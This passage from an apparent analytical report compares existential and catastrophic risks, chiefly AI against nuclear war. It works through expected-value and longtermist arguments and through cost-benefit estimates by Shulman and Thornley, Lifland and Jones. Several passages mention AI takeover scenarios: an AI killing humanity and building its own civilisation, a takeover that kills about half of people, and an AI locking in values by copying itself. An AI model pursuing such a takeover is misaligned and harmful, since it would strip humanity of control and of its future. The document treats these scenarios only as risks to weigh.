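If a nuclear war carries an 8% chance of permanent collapse, and a permanent collapse is also worth 5, the expected value after the war is 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 5, or 92.4. The war has removed less than 8% of the value, so it is a risk factor rather than an existential catastrophe. The existential catastrophe happens only if recovery later becomes very unlikely. A ranking that counted only events that were existential catastrophes from the start would miss this part of the danger.

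Expected value also depends on what people know. Greaves describes a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. When people find out, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the discovery does not cause the harm. She therefore suggests measuring what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal.

The same distinction matters for risk factors. Countries might be more likely to fight a nuclear war if cooperation between them had already broken down, and that breakdown might also lead them to handle AI badly, even if the war never happened. If so, existential risk would be higher in worlds with a nuclear war than in worlds without one, but the war would not cause all of the difference.

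An expected-value definition does not by itself require the harm to last. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an enormous number of people, tortures them and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could be as bad as extinction, but the loss would be temporary. She suggests requiring the harm to be permanent to exclude such cases, which differ from the threats people worry about. The million-year rule in the 2023 collaboration is a strict version of that requirement, and nobody will be able to check the result.

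The definition matters most for AI takeovers. Greaves argues that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if the successors are also intelligent and capable of well-being. Someone who expects AI systems to create a flourishing civilisation of their own might count a peaceful takeover as a small loss or none, while someone who expects them to fill the future with things of no value would count it as nearly as bad as extinction. These two people could rank AI differently even if they agreed on the probability of a takeover and how many people it would kill.

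## Should extinction count for far more than a disaster with survivors?

If only people alive today count, extinction is ten times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 10% of them. Many philosophers think it is far worse, because it would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. This argument is central to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. It also supports ranking AI first among global hazards, because extinction makes up an unusually large share of the risk forecast for AI.

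### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

If only deaths counted, the majority would be right. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. But Parfit was thinking of the future. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If all of that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second.

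If the survivors of the first war would recover, the second difference becomes larger than the first once extinction prevents more than 7.84 billion future lives, about one more generation of today's size.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people would have had. Others put little value on total happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret that the greatest achievements in these areas never came. This second group can treat extinction as uniquely bad without adding up the happiness of unborn people.

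### Bostrom and Beckstead on the size of the future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that people could settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10 trillion stars, and that 10 billion people could live around each star. On those assumptions, he estimated that more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement was delayed.

Bostrom took this as a reason to prioritize reducing existential risk over developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

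In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimates the number of future lives without assuming any space travel. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ (10 million billion) more lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

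Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He did not present it as an absolute principle, because people have other moral aims. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out extinction altogether, people following maximin would assume that it was coming and enjoy themselves while they could.

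The 10¹⁶ figure describes a future that humanity may never reach, which Beckstead (2013) allowed for in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He gave humanity or its descendants at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if they did, at least a 1% chance of settling other stars and lasting 100 trillion years. Multiplying these figures gives 10 billion expected years. Lowering existential risk by one in a million would add 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. A dramatic improvement in ordinary life might make this century go twice as well, the equivalent of adding one century.

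Beckstead's calculation needs four assumptions:

- The value of history is roughly the sum of the values of its periods.
- A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- It makes no difference when a period occurs.
- A gamble is worth its expected value.

Many economists reject the third assumption and discount later benefits. Beckstead answers with an example of Parfit's, in which somebody buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it. The injury is just as bad in 110 years as in 10, but a discount rate of 5% a year would make the earlier injury count more than 100 times as much.

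### How many future lives would put AI ahead?

Suppose that *N* people are alive and that extinction would also prevent *F* future lives. Extinction then costs *N* + *F* lives, and a catastrophe that kills 10% of people costs 0.1 × *N*. Dividing one by the other gives the weight of extinction:

Weight = 10 × (1 + *F*/*N*)

The next table applies this to the XPT superforecasters' figures for 2100. It shows the expected loss of present and future lives from AI divided by the expected loss from nuclear weapons. The last two columns assume that catastrophes with survivors kill 10% or 50% of people. The durations assume a steady population of 8 billion people who live for 80 years, which means 100 million births a year.

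| Future lives lost (*F*) | Time needed for that many births | Weight of extinction | AI divided by nuclear, 10% toll | AI divided by nuclear, 50% toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | 80 years | 20 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 80 billion | 800 years | 110 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 800 billion | 8,000 years | 1,010 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 million years | 12.5 million | 5.1 | 5.1 |

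If extinction would prevent 800 billion future lives, AI is four to five times as serious as nuclear weapons. AI becomes the more serious hazard once the number of future lives exceeds about 20 billion, assuming that catastrophes with survivors kill half of all people for both hazards. Even if nuclear catastrophes with survivors killed 99% of people and AI catastrophes with survivors killed only 10%, the threshold would be about 89 billion, or roughly 900 years of births.

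AI's lead cannot exceed a factor of 5.1, however many future lives there are, because that is the ratio of the two extinction forecasts (0.38% and 0.074%). When *F* is large, the order depends almost entirely on these forecasts, so an error of a factor of five in either one could remove the lead.

Counting future lives also changes the comparison with smaller disasters. Across disasters of every size, the highest estimate for war was about 250 million expected deaths, compared with 44 million for AI. AI's expected toll exceeds that estimate for war if extinction would prevent more than about 67 billion lives. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ lives, the superforecasters' 0.0018% chance of extinction from a natural pathogen amounts to an expected loss of 180 billion lives, far more than all the expected deaths from disasters with survivors.

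These weights assume that survivors recover. If one in 1,000 catastrophes that killed 10% of people also destroyed humanity's whole future, extinction would count for at most 1,000 times as much as an average catastrophe of that size.

### Do most people share Parfit's judgment?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

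Some participants answered without any prompt. Others first read either a reminder to consider the long-term consequences or a description in which any survivors eventually enjoy a very long and happy future. The table shows the share who thought the second difference was greater, as Parfit did.

| Group | Total sample | No prompt | Long-term reminder | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 1,251 | 23% | 50% | 77% |
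| American public | 855 | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 196 | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People whose main cause is reducing existential risk | 71 | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues suggest that they disagree because they focus on the victims and overlook the long term. As evidence, they report that 44% of the British group agreed with Parfit when the victims were zebras, and 47% did when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. The American figures were 35% and 29%, but the 29% was not reliably different from the 19% who agreed without a prompt.

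The reminder may have worked partly by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted, since it said that extinction would leave "no future for humanity". Even so, most Americans who read it thought the first difference was greater. Describing a very good future grants much of what Parfit's argument assumes, so the 77% result shows that people accept his conclusion when they are told, rightly or not, that survival leads to such a future.

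Newer surveys find the same reluctance to put extinction above everything else. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median American in one survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

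Coleman and colleagues also gave participants ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value, but it did not raise the priority participants gave to extinction. These results matter for politics, but popular opinion cannot settle how much future people should count.

### People who will never be born

A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who are never born do not suffer from missing out on life, so on a strict version of this view *F* is zero. The ranking then depends on the deaths of people alive now, and AI and nuclear weapons nearly tied on that measure in the superforecasters' figures.

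Bostrom accepted much of this in 2003. He calculated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive, a disaster on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. He added that medical advances might let some of those people live long enough to enjoy a future in which space has been settled, so extinction could deprive them of far more. But they would also lose that future if they died of old age first, so a person-affecting utilitarian might want faster technological progress, even if it meant somewhat less safety.

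Strict person-affecting views have awkward consequences. Parfit considered an energy policy that could cause a catastrophe in the distant future. The policy also affects which people are born, so its victims would never have existed without it. It is therefore worse for nobody, yet choosing it seems plainly wrong. In a simpler case from Beckstead, a choice decides whether the future contains 10 billion people with excellent lives or a vast number of entirely different people whose lives are barely worth living. On a strict view, neither future is better.

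More moderate versions give the extra people some weight. If each counted for a thousandth of a person alive today, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people would count as 10¹³, still 1,250 times the present population. The present generation would matter most in the calculation only if the fraction were very close to zero.

On another view, which Mogensen describes in *What does the future ask of us?*, an extra happy life makes the world neither better nor worse, but an extra miserable life makes it worse. Someone who accepts this could still care a great deal about the distant future, but would have no reason to regret that extinction prevents happy lives. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that vast numbers of people will probably exist whatever anyone does now, which makes the long-term effects of present choices more important even if creating people has no value. That is a reason to fear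 a permanent dictatorship or loss of human control more than extinction, because people would have to live through those outcomes.

Each extra life might also count for less as the number of lives grows. Beckstead objects with a story in which leaders decide to build a defence against asteroids for the sake of later generations, then learn that a huge, happy civilisation once existed in an unreachable part of the universe. If extra lives count for less when there have already been many, this news makes the defence less valuable, which Beckstead finds hard to believe.

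### What if the danger never passes?

The philosopher David Thorstad raises another objection in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). He argues that high existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, because a species that faces the same danger every century cannot expect to last long. People who think the risk is very high often draw the opposite conclusion, that reducing it is enormously valuable.

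If the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, the expected number of further centuries humanity completes is (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*. The table uses some of the report's earlier estimates as century-long risks and assumes 10 billion births per century.

| Constant risk per century | Expected further centuries | Future lives (*F*) | Weight of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
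| 1 in 6 (Ord's total existential risk) | 5 | 50 billion | 73 |
| 6% (XPT domain experts) | 16 | 160 billion | 210 |
| 1% (XPT superforecasters) | 99 | 990 billion | 1,250 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 100 trillion | 125,000 |

A constant high risk also limits what anyone can gain by making this century safer. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and people halve it in this one. Their chance of surviving this century rises by ten percentage points, and survival would mean five expected centuries, counting this one, so they gain half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds one percentage point to the chance of 50 expected centuries, which is also a gain of half a century. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century in either case, whereas Beckstead calculated a gain of 100 centuries from a reduction of one in a million.

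The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be safer. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from the same book, Parfit (1984) expected the next few centuries to be the most important in history. Beckstead thought that settling many planets would make extinction much less likely, because one disaster would be unlikely to destroy them all. Distance would probably protect people better from a war or a pathogen than from a hostile AI, which could follow them.

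The risk would have to fall a long way to give humanity an astronomically long future. If it were 1 in 6 per century for two more centuries and 1% per century after that, humanity could expect about 70 further centuries. If it instead fell to 1 in 100,000 per century, humanity could expect about 69,000. Even a 1% chance of that larger fall adds nearly 700 expected centuries. Thorstad's argument therefore removes the astronomical numbers only for people who are almost certain that the risk will stay high.

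AI can still rank above nuclear weapons even if the objection holds. With a constant risk of 1 in 6 and 50 billion future lives at stake, AI leads by a factor of about three on the superforecasters' figures if catastrophes with survivors kill 10% of people, and by about one and a half if they kill 50%. AI would still rank below the highest estimate for war, which it would overtake only at about 67 billion future lives.

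### Would the future be worth having?

All these calculations assume that future lives would be good. Greaves notes two reasons to doubt this. Some people think preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness, and some think humans harm other species so much that early extinction would be an improvement.

The ranking can change drastically depending on how likely future lives are to be good. Suppose there is a 60% chance that future lives are as good as present ones and a 40% chance that they are as bad as present ones are good. The average future life is then worth 0.2 of a present life, and *F* counts for a fifth as much. If the chances are reversed, the average is −0.2, and extinction would prevent more harm than it caused once *F* exceeded 40 billion. The hazards most likely to cause extinction would then look better than those that leave survivors.

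*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, shows how two fairly ordinary beliefs can lead to the conclusion that extinction would be better than survival. Many people would see a happy society of 100 billion as close to the best possible future, which suggests there is a limit to how good things can get. But a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, with no limit. With about 10²² star systems in reach, even a minuscule chance that somebody fills them with suffering would outweigh all the good that survival could bring.

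Parfit had tested a similar combination in 1984 and found it unbelievable. He imagined an enormous future population in which one in every 10 billion people has a disease that makes life not worth living, and nearly everyone else is much happier than people are now. If the value of happy lives is limited within each century but the badness of miserable lives is not, the outcome is very bad when all these people live in one century and very good when the same lives are spread over many.

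Beckstead expected later periods to be better than the present if people keep a decent share of their values. The American participants in Schubert and colleagues' first study were less hopeful, and on average expected a future only slightly better than the present. Nobody has evidence about life in a thousand years that could settle the question. This objection is the only one that could reverse the ranking rather than weaken it.

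The ranking also depends on the value of any civilisation that an AI built after killing everyone. If that civilisation had more than about 80% of the value of the human future, a nuclear extinction that left nobody behind would count for more than extinction by AI on the superforecasters' figures, even though they thought the nuclear extinction only a fifth as likely. A future filled with suffering would count against AI more than an empty one.

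### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction saves 10,000 lives in expectation. It would beat a project certain to save 5,000 people, and it would almost certainly achieve nothing. Larger futures make this worse. Bostrom also considers 10⁵² lives simulated on computers and gives that figure a 1% chance of being right. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10³⁰ lives. (His text has the lower figure of 10²⁰.)

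Beckstead calls the extreme form of this reasoning fanaticism. A fanatic prefers any chance, however small, of an infinitely good outcome to any chance of a finite good. Beckstead shows that his own simplest assumptions lead to fanaticism, but that avoiding it means giving up other principles that seem just as obvious. For example, a person who assumes that value has an upper limit becomes extremely cautious once things are going very well, and turns down gambles with a tiny risk and a huge gain. Beckstead has no solution, and recommends that people keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully".

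This is a serious problem for someone comparing an unlikely way to save lives with a sure one, but it matters less for ranking AI against nuclear war. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people insure against risks of that size. Even if a cautious reader counted only the next 1,000 years, which would include 100 billion future lives, AI would still be two to four times as serious as nuclear weapons on the superforecasters' figures.

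Bostrom argues that when an analysis finds a minuscule risk, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Grilo, for example, estimates the risk from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year. If there is a 1% chance that he is wrong and the superforecasters' 0.074% is right, the overall risk by 2100 is about 0.00074%, more than 10,000 times what his estimate implies. AI would still rank far above nuclear war, but with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the nuclear risk would amount to an expected loss of 74 billion lives.

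### Survival or a better future

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped develop longtermism, accepts that the far future matters enormously but doubts that preventing existential catastrophe is the only good way to improve it. He made this case in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) and *Beyond Existential Risk* developed it further.

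The value of the future depends on the probability of avoiding catastrophe and on how well things go if people avoid it. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 90% and that the surviving world would achieve 20% of what is possible, for an expected value of 18%. Removing all the risk would raise that to 20%. Improving the surviving world from 20% to 25%, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 22.5%. The further people expect the surviving world to fall short of the best possible future, the more they can gain by improving it.

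*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a case in which following maxipok leads to the worse option. Small terrorist groups can make weapons that could kill everyone. A world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would be more authoritarian and would reduce the value of all future civilisation by 5%. Following maxipok means choosing the government, although the future's expected value is 95% of its full value with the government and 99% without it.

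In defence, Bostrom argues that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. Extinction is plainly among the very bad ones, and he suggests that any sufficiently good civilisation would gradually approach the best one. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a future of almost any quality could result if a permanent dictator never learned what is good or did not care, or if groups with different values divided up space between them.

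Sceptics could also answer that only extinction is permanent, because laws, values and dictatorships fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that an advanced AI could copy itself exactly and enforce the same constitution indefinitely. It estimates that values or institutions are at least as likely to become fixed in this way this century as humanity is to go extinct. In 2013, Beckstead made a related argument for improving the general course of history instead of following maxipok. A lasting change that improved the future by only 1% could be worth more than a small cut in existential risk, especially if it was easier to achieve.

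None of this lowers AI's rank, but it does mean that the probability of extinction measures only part of what is at stake. According to the paper, values and institutions would become permanent mainly through AI, so AI would matter even if it never killed anyone.

### What a reader has to accept

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and MacAskill, argues that a broad range of moral views prioritize the far future. Ranking hazards by their risk of extinction requires more specific commitments, and how many depends on the purpose of the ranking.

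The superforecasters' figures put AI clearly ahead of nuclear war only for a reader who thinks it is good for worthwhile lives to come into existence, or at least that future achievements matter in a similar way. The reader must also expect the human future to be good on balance and better than whatever an AI would replace it with, and expect humanity to recover from most disasters that leave survivors. For this ranking to hold, humanity would need to last only some centuries.

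A reader who holds that extinction outweighs every smaller disaster must see a real chance of a very long future, and must accept judging by expected value even when it depends on unlikely outcomes. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, concedes that if we relax these conditions enough, other priorities such as health in poor countries become more pressing. Ranking hazards by extinction risk alone also requires believing that nothing people do now, apart from changing that risk, will affect the far future much.

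By the XPT domain experts' estimates, AI ranks above nuclear war even if future lives are given no weight. Readers who trust those experts more than the XPT's superforecasters therefore don't need this argument to rank the two hazards.

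## Should priorities follow the deaths of people alive today?

Readers who give no weight to people who may never be born can still compare hazards by how many people alive today each is expected to kill, or by how many years of life those people would lose.

Counting only the deaths of people alive today avoids disputes over the value of future lives. It also suits elected governments, which answer to living voters. American agencies already estimate how many deaths a proposed rule on road safety or air pollution would prevent, and compare the value of those lives with the rule's cost.

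For some hazards, the outcomes are also closer to experience. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the precautions they propose would cost. Pandemics that bad come about once a century, so this would mean removing a fifth of the risk. The calculation can rely on past pandemics instead of forecasts of an unprecedented disaster, but there is no comparable record for AI.

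### A cost-benefit test for catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley then apply the same method to far larger disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than a tenth of humanity.

Their calculation starts with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 5% for a full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, each person has a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

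They propose a set of precautions that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. These include prototype vaccines, a network that tests wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume the full set would cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

They price the benefit using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $7 million as the low end of its range in 2021, and its main figure was $11.8 million.

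| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's chance of dying (0.1 points × 5/9) | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved, among 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part that benefits Americans already alive (80%) | $517 billion |

The benefits exceed the $400 billion cost even when only Americans alive today count. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than 20 times the cost, using the department's main figure and a 3% discount rate.

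The weakest step is the estimate that the precautions would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which they do not derive from evidence about the precautions' effect. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they judge that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. That is a thirtieth of the risk if the risk is 1.85% per decade, but a third if the risk is ten times lower.

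The argument adds up the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI to justify one set of precautions, so it doesn't need to rank them. The proposed spending isn't proportional to the risks either. AI accounts for more than half of the 17%, but Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, the same for nuclear risk, and about $300 billion for biological risk. At $646 billion per 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in 65,000. The biological spending would have to lower it by about one in 2,200.

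### How different would a longtermist budget be?

A government that gave overwhelming moral weight to the loss of future generations would spend much more. Shulman and Thornley suggest that it might build sealed underground colonies, pay researchers to abandon slightly dangerous technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. They argue that voters would not put up with this for long. A policy based on present lives could last, and they think it would reduce existential risk almost as much.

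One reason is that the same projects often serve both aims. AI safety research and pandemic prevention are among the best ways to reduce existential risk, and both already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The other reason is that precautions have diminishing returns, because they partly duplicate one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1%. If safer laboratories halved the first chance, the overall risk would fall by half a percentage point. If a detection network had already halved the second chance, the same laboratory improvements would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a point.

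The two policies differ most in how they rank nuclear war. On Ord's figures, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, but only twice as likely to cause a disaster on the scale that Shulman and Thornley consider (10% against 5%). A longtermist government with the same total budget would therefore probably move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley expect this to have little effect on existential risk, since the best AI and pandemic projects would already have funding. That is plausible if the best projects are cheap, but it would be wrong if making AI safe required something most voters would reject, such as giving up valuable technology for decades.

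### What donors can buy

A project can pass a government's test and still be a poor use of a donor's money. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland compared the costs of saving lives, giving no weight to future generations.

| Way of saving lives | Rough cost per present life saved |
|---|---|
| Preventing AI catastrophe | $375 |
| Improving animal welfare (in equivalent human lives) | $450 |
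| Preventing biological catastrophe | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health charities, such as those that give out bed nets | $4,500 |

AI ranks first, but most of these cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and Lifland doubted that such rough numbers could justify a strong preference. He concluded that putting existential risks well ahead of everything else may require caring about future people.

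The order of AI and nuclear war is especially easy to reverse. Lifland meant to assume that nuclear risk was as easy to reduce as biological risk. But the nuclear estimate assumes that removing each 1% of the risk costs $25 billion, while the biological estimate of $1,000 per life implies about $2.5 billion. At $2.5 billion, reducing nuclear risk would cost $125 per life saved, a third of the cost for AI.

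Several people replied that AI is dangerous enough to come first even if only people alive today are counted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked whether the chance that AI could kill everyone was not reason enough by itself. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered that it depends on what AI is compared with. The worst nuclear war might kill 1 to 2 billion people, while extinction would kill 8 billion, or four to eight times as many. Counting future people makes the gap vastly larger.

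Lifland's estimate of the cost per life saved by reducing AI risk depends on how high that risk is. He assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would remove 1% of the risk, and he uses Ord's estimate of 10% for the risk itself. With 8 billion people alive, that is $3 billion for 8 million expected lives saved (8 billion × 1% × 10%), or $375 per life. The next table changes only the size of the risk.

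| Chance that AI kills everyone | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|
| 10% (Ord, for existential catastrophe) | $375 |
| 3% (XPT domain experts) | $1,250 |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | $9,900 |

AI work beats the health charities only if the risk is above about 0.8%, so the reply to Lifland holds on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'.

The cost of reducing the risk is just as uncertain. A commenter on Lifland's post guessed that each dollar after the first billion might do only a tenth to a hundredth as much good. That would raise the $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500.

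Lifland agreed that society as a whole should spend more on these risks. This fits with Shulman and Thornley's conclusion, because an American agency that values a life at $7 million will spend up to about 1,500 times as much to save one as a donor who can save a life for $4,500.

### An economist's budget for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much the United States should spend on AI risk for the sake of people already alive. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill around 0.3% of them. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

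In Jones's model, each extra dollar spent on precautions removes less risk than the one before. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Precautions can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

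| Assumption | Best yearly spending | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% of output | 0.67% |
| AI risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Precautions can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The average answer was 8.1% of output, and 65% of the runs gave at least 1%. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, 1% would be more than $310 billion a year.

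In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero, because the first dollar spent would buy too little safety to be worth it. In the main case, where the risk is 1%, people would give up 60% of a year's output to remove all the removable risk. Multiplying 0.6 by ten years and by the 50% effectiveness of spending gives 3, and Jones's rule of thumb is to spend nothing when this number is below 1. If the risk is 0.1%, the number falls to 0.3. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2050 was 0.03%, so a government that accepted it, along with Jones's other assumptions, would spend nothing.

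The last row of the table gives some support to Shulman and Thornley's claim about diminishing returns. Counting one future generation nearly doubles the spending but lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. But the model assumes that spending cannot push the risk below 0.5%, and a committed longtermist would count far more than one generation.

Jones's model does not rank AI against other hazards, although Jones notes that it could also cover asteroids or climate change. Valuing present lives can even be a reason to accept risk from AI. In an earlier paper, *'The AI Dilemma'*, Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI would greatly reduce deaths from disease. A forum post that extends this paper allows for economic growth without advanced AI and for a pause to improve safety, both of which weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

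### Years of life

A death at 8 takes away more life than a death at 80, so some analysts count years of life lost instead of deaths. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, assumes a world population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. In a sudden extinction, each person would lose about 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total.

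Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would remove a hundredth of that risk. The average cost was $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis judged this worse value than the best global health charities but better than much of the extra health spending in rich countries.

At 32.5 years per person, Lifland's $375 per life is about $12 per year of life, several hundred times less than Lewis's average. Most of the gap arises because Lifland used ten times Lewis's risk estimate and assumed that removing a hundredth of that risk would cost $3 billion in total, whereas Lewis's programme would cost $100 billion over the century.

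Counting years of life saved instead of lives narrows AI's lead over health charities that mainly save young children. If a child who survives malaria gains 60 years, $4,500 per life is $75 per year of life. On Lifland's numbers, AI work is then about six times as cost-effective as the charities, instead of 12 times.

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can also change how hazards compare. One pandemic model implied 190 million deaths over 75 years, compared with 44 million from AI on the superforecasters' medians. Suppose the pandemics mostly killed old people with ten years left to live (an invented figure), while AI killed people of all ages. The pandemics would take 1.9 billion years of life and AI about 1.4 billion, so most of the gap would disappear. Extinction would take the same number of years whatever caused it, so counting years does not distinguish extinction by AI from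 extinction by nuclear war.

Shulman and Thornley also tried this approach. Valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000 cuts the benefit of their programme from $646 billion to $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, an older figure that American researchers still often use, the whole programme would fail a cost-benefit test on their cautious assumptions, although they believe many of its parts would pass.

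The date of a disaster matters even more, because many people alive today will have died by 2075 and most of the rest will be old. Someone who cares only about people now living should therefore give less weight to later disasters. Lewis points out that this makes near-term risks especially important.

Giving less weight to deaths after 2050 can remove AI's narrow lead on the superforecasters' figures. If catastrophes with survivors kill 10% of people, AI accounts for 8 million expected deaths by 2050 and another 36 million by 2100. Nuclear weapons account for 15 million and 22 million over the same periods. If a death after 2050 counts for half as much as an earlier one, the two hazards tie at about 26 million. If it counts for a quarter, nuclear weapons lead by about 21 million to 17 million. Even a quarter may be too high for deaths in the 2070s if the measure is years of life lost by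 people alive now. On the domain experts' figures, AI leads whatever weight later deaths get, because it is already well ahead by 2050.

Another version of the person-affecting view counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, including people not yet born. This makes a bomb with a thousand-year timer as bad as one that kills the same number of people today. Because later deaths count in full on this view, AI still ranks first.

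### Losses that a count of present deaths leaves out

Like any death count, this one leaves out AI takeovers that kill nobody. Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem only by treating Ord's 10% chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their average death toll may still be about right, since they assume that five-ninths of people (56%) die, and Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half.

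Measures of healthy life could include part of the harm to people who survive. If an AI takeover left all 8 billion people alive but made their lives half as good, the loss would equal 4 billion deaths. A 1% chance of that outcome would add the equivalent of 40 million expected deaths, nearly doubling AI's 44 million (the 1% and the halving are both invented). But researchers have no agreed way to measure how much worse life would be under AI control, and some people might not feel worse off.

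Counting only present lives also places little value on helping humanity recover. A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive might prevent extinction, but it would save almost none of the people living today. Anyone who thinks the loss of later generations is a great harm will consider this a serious omission.

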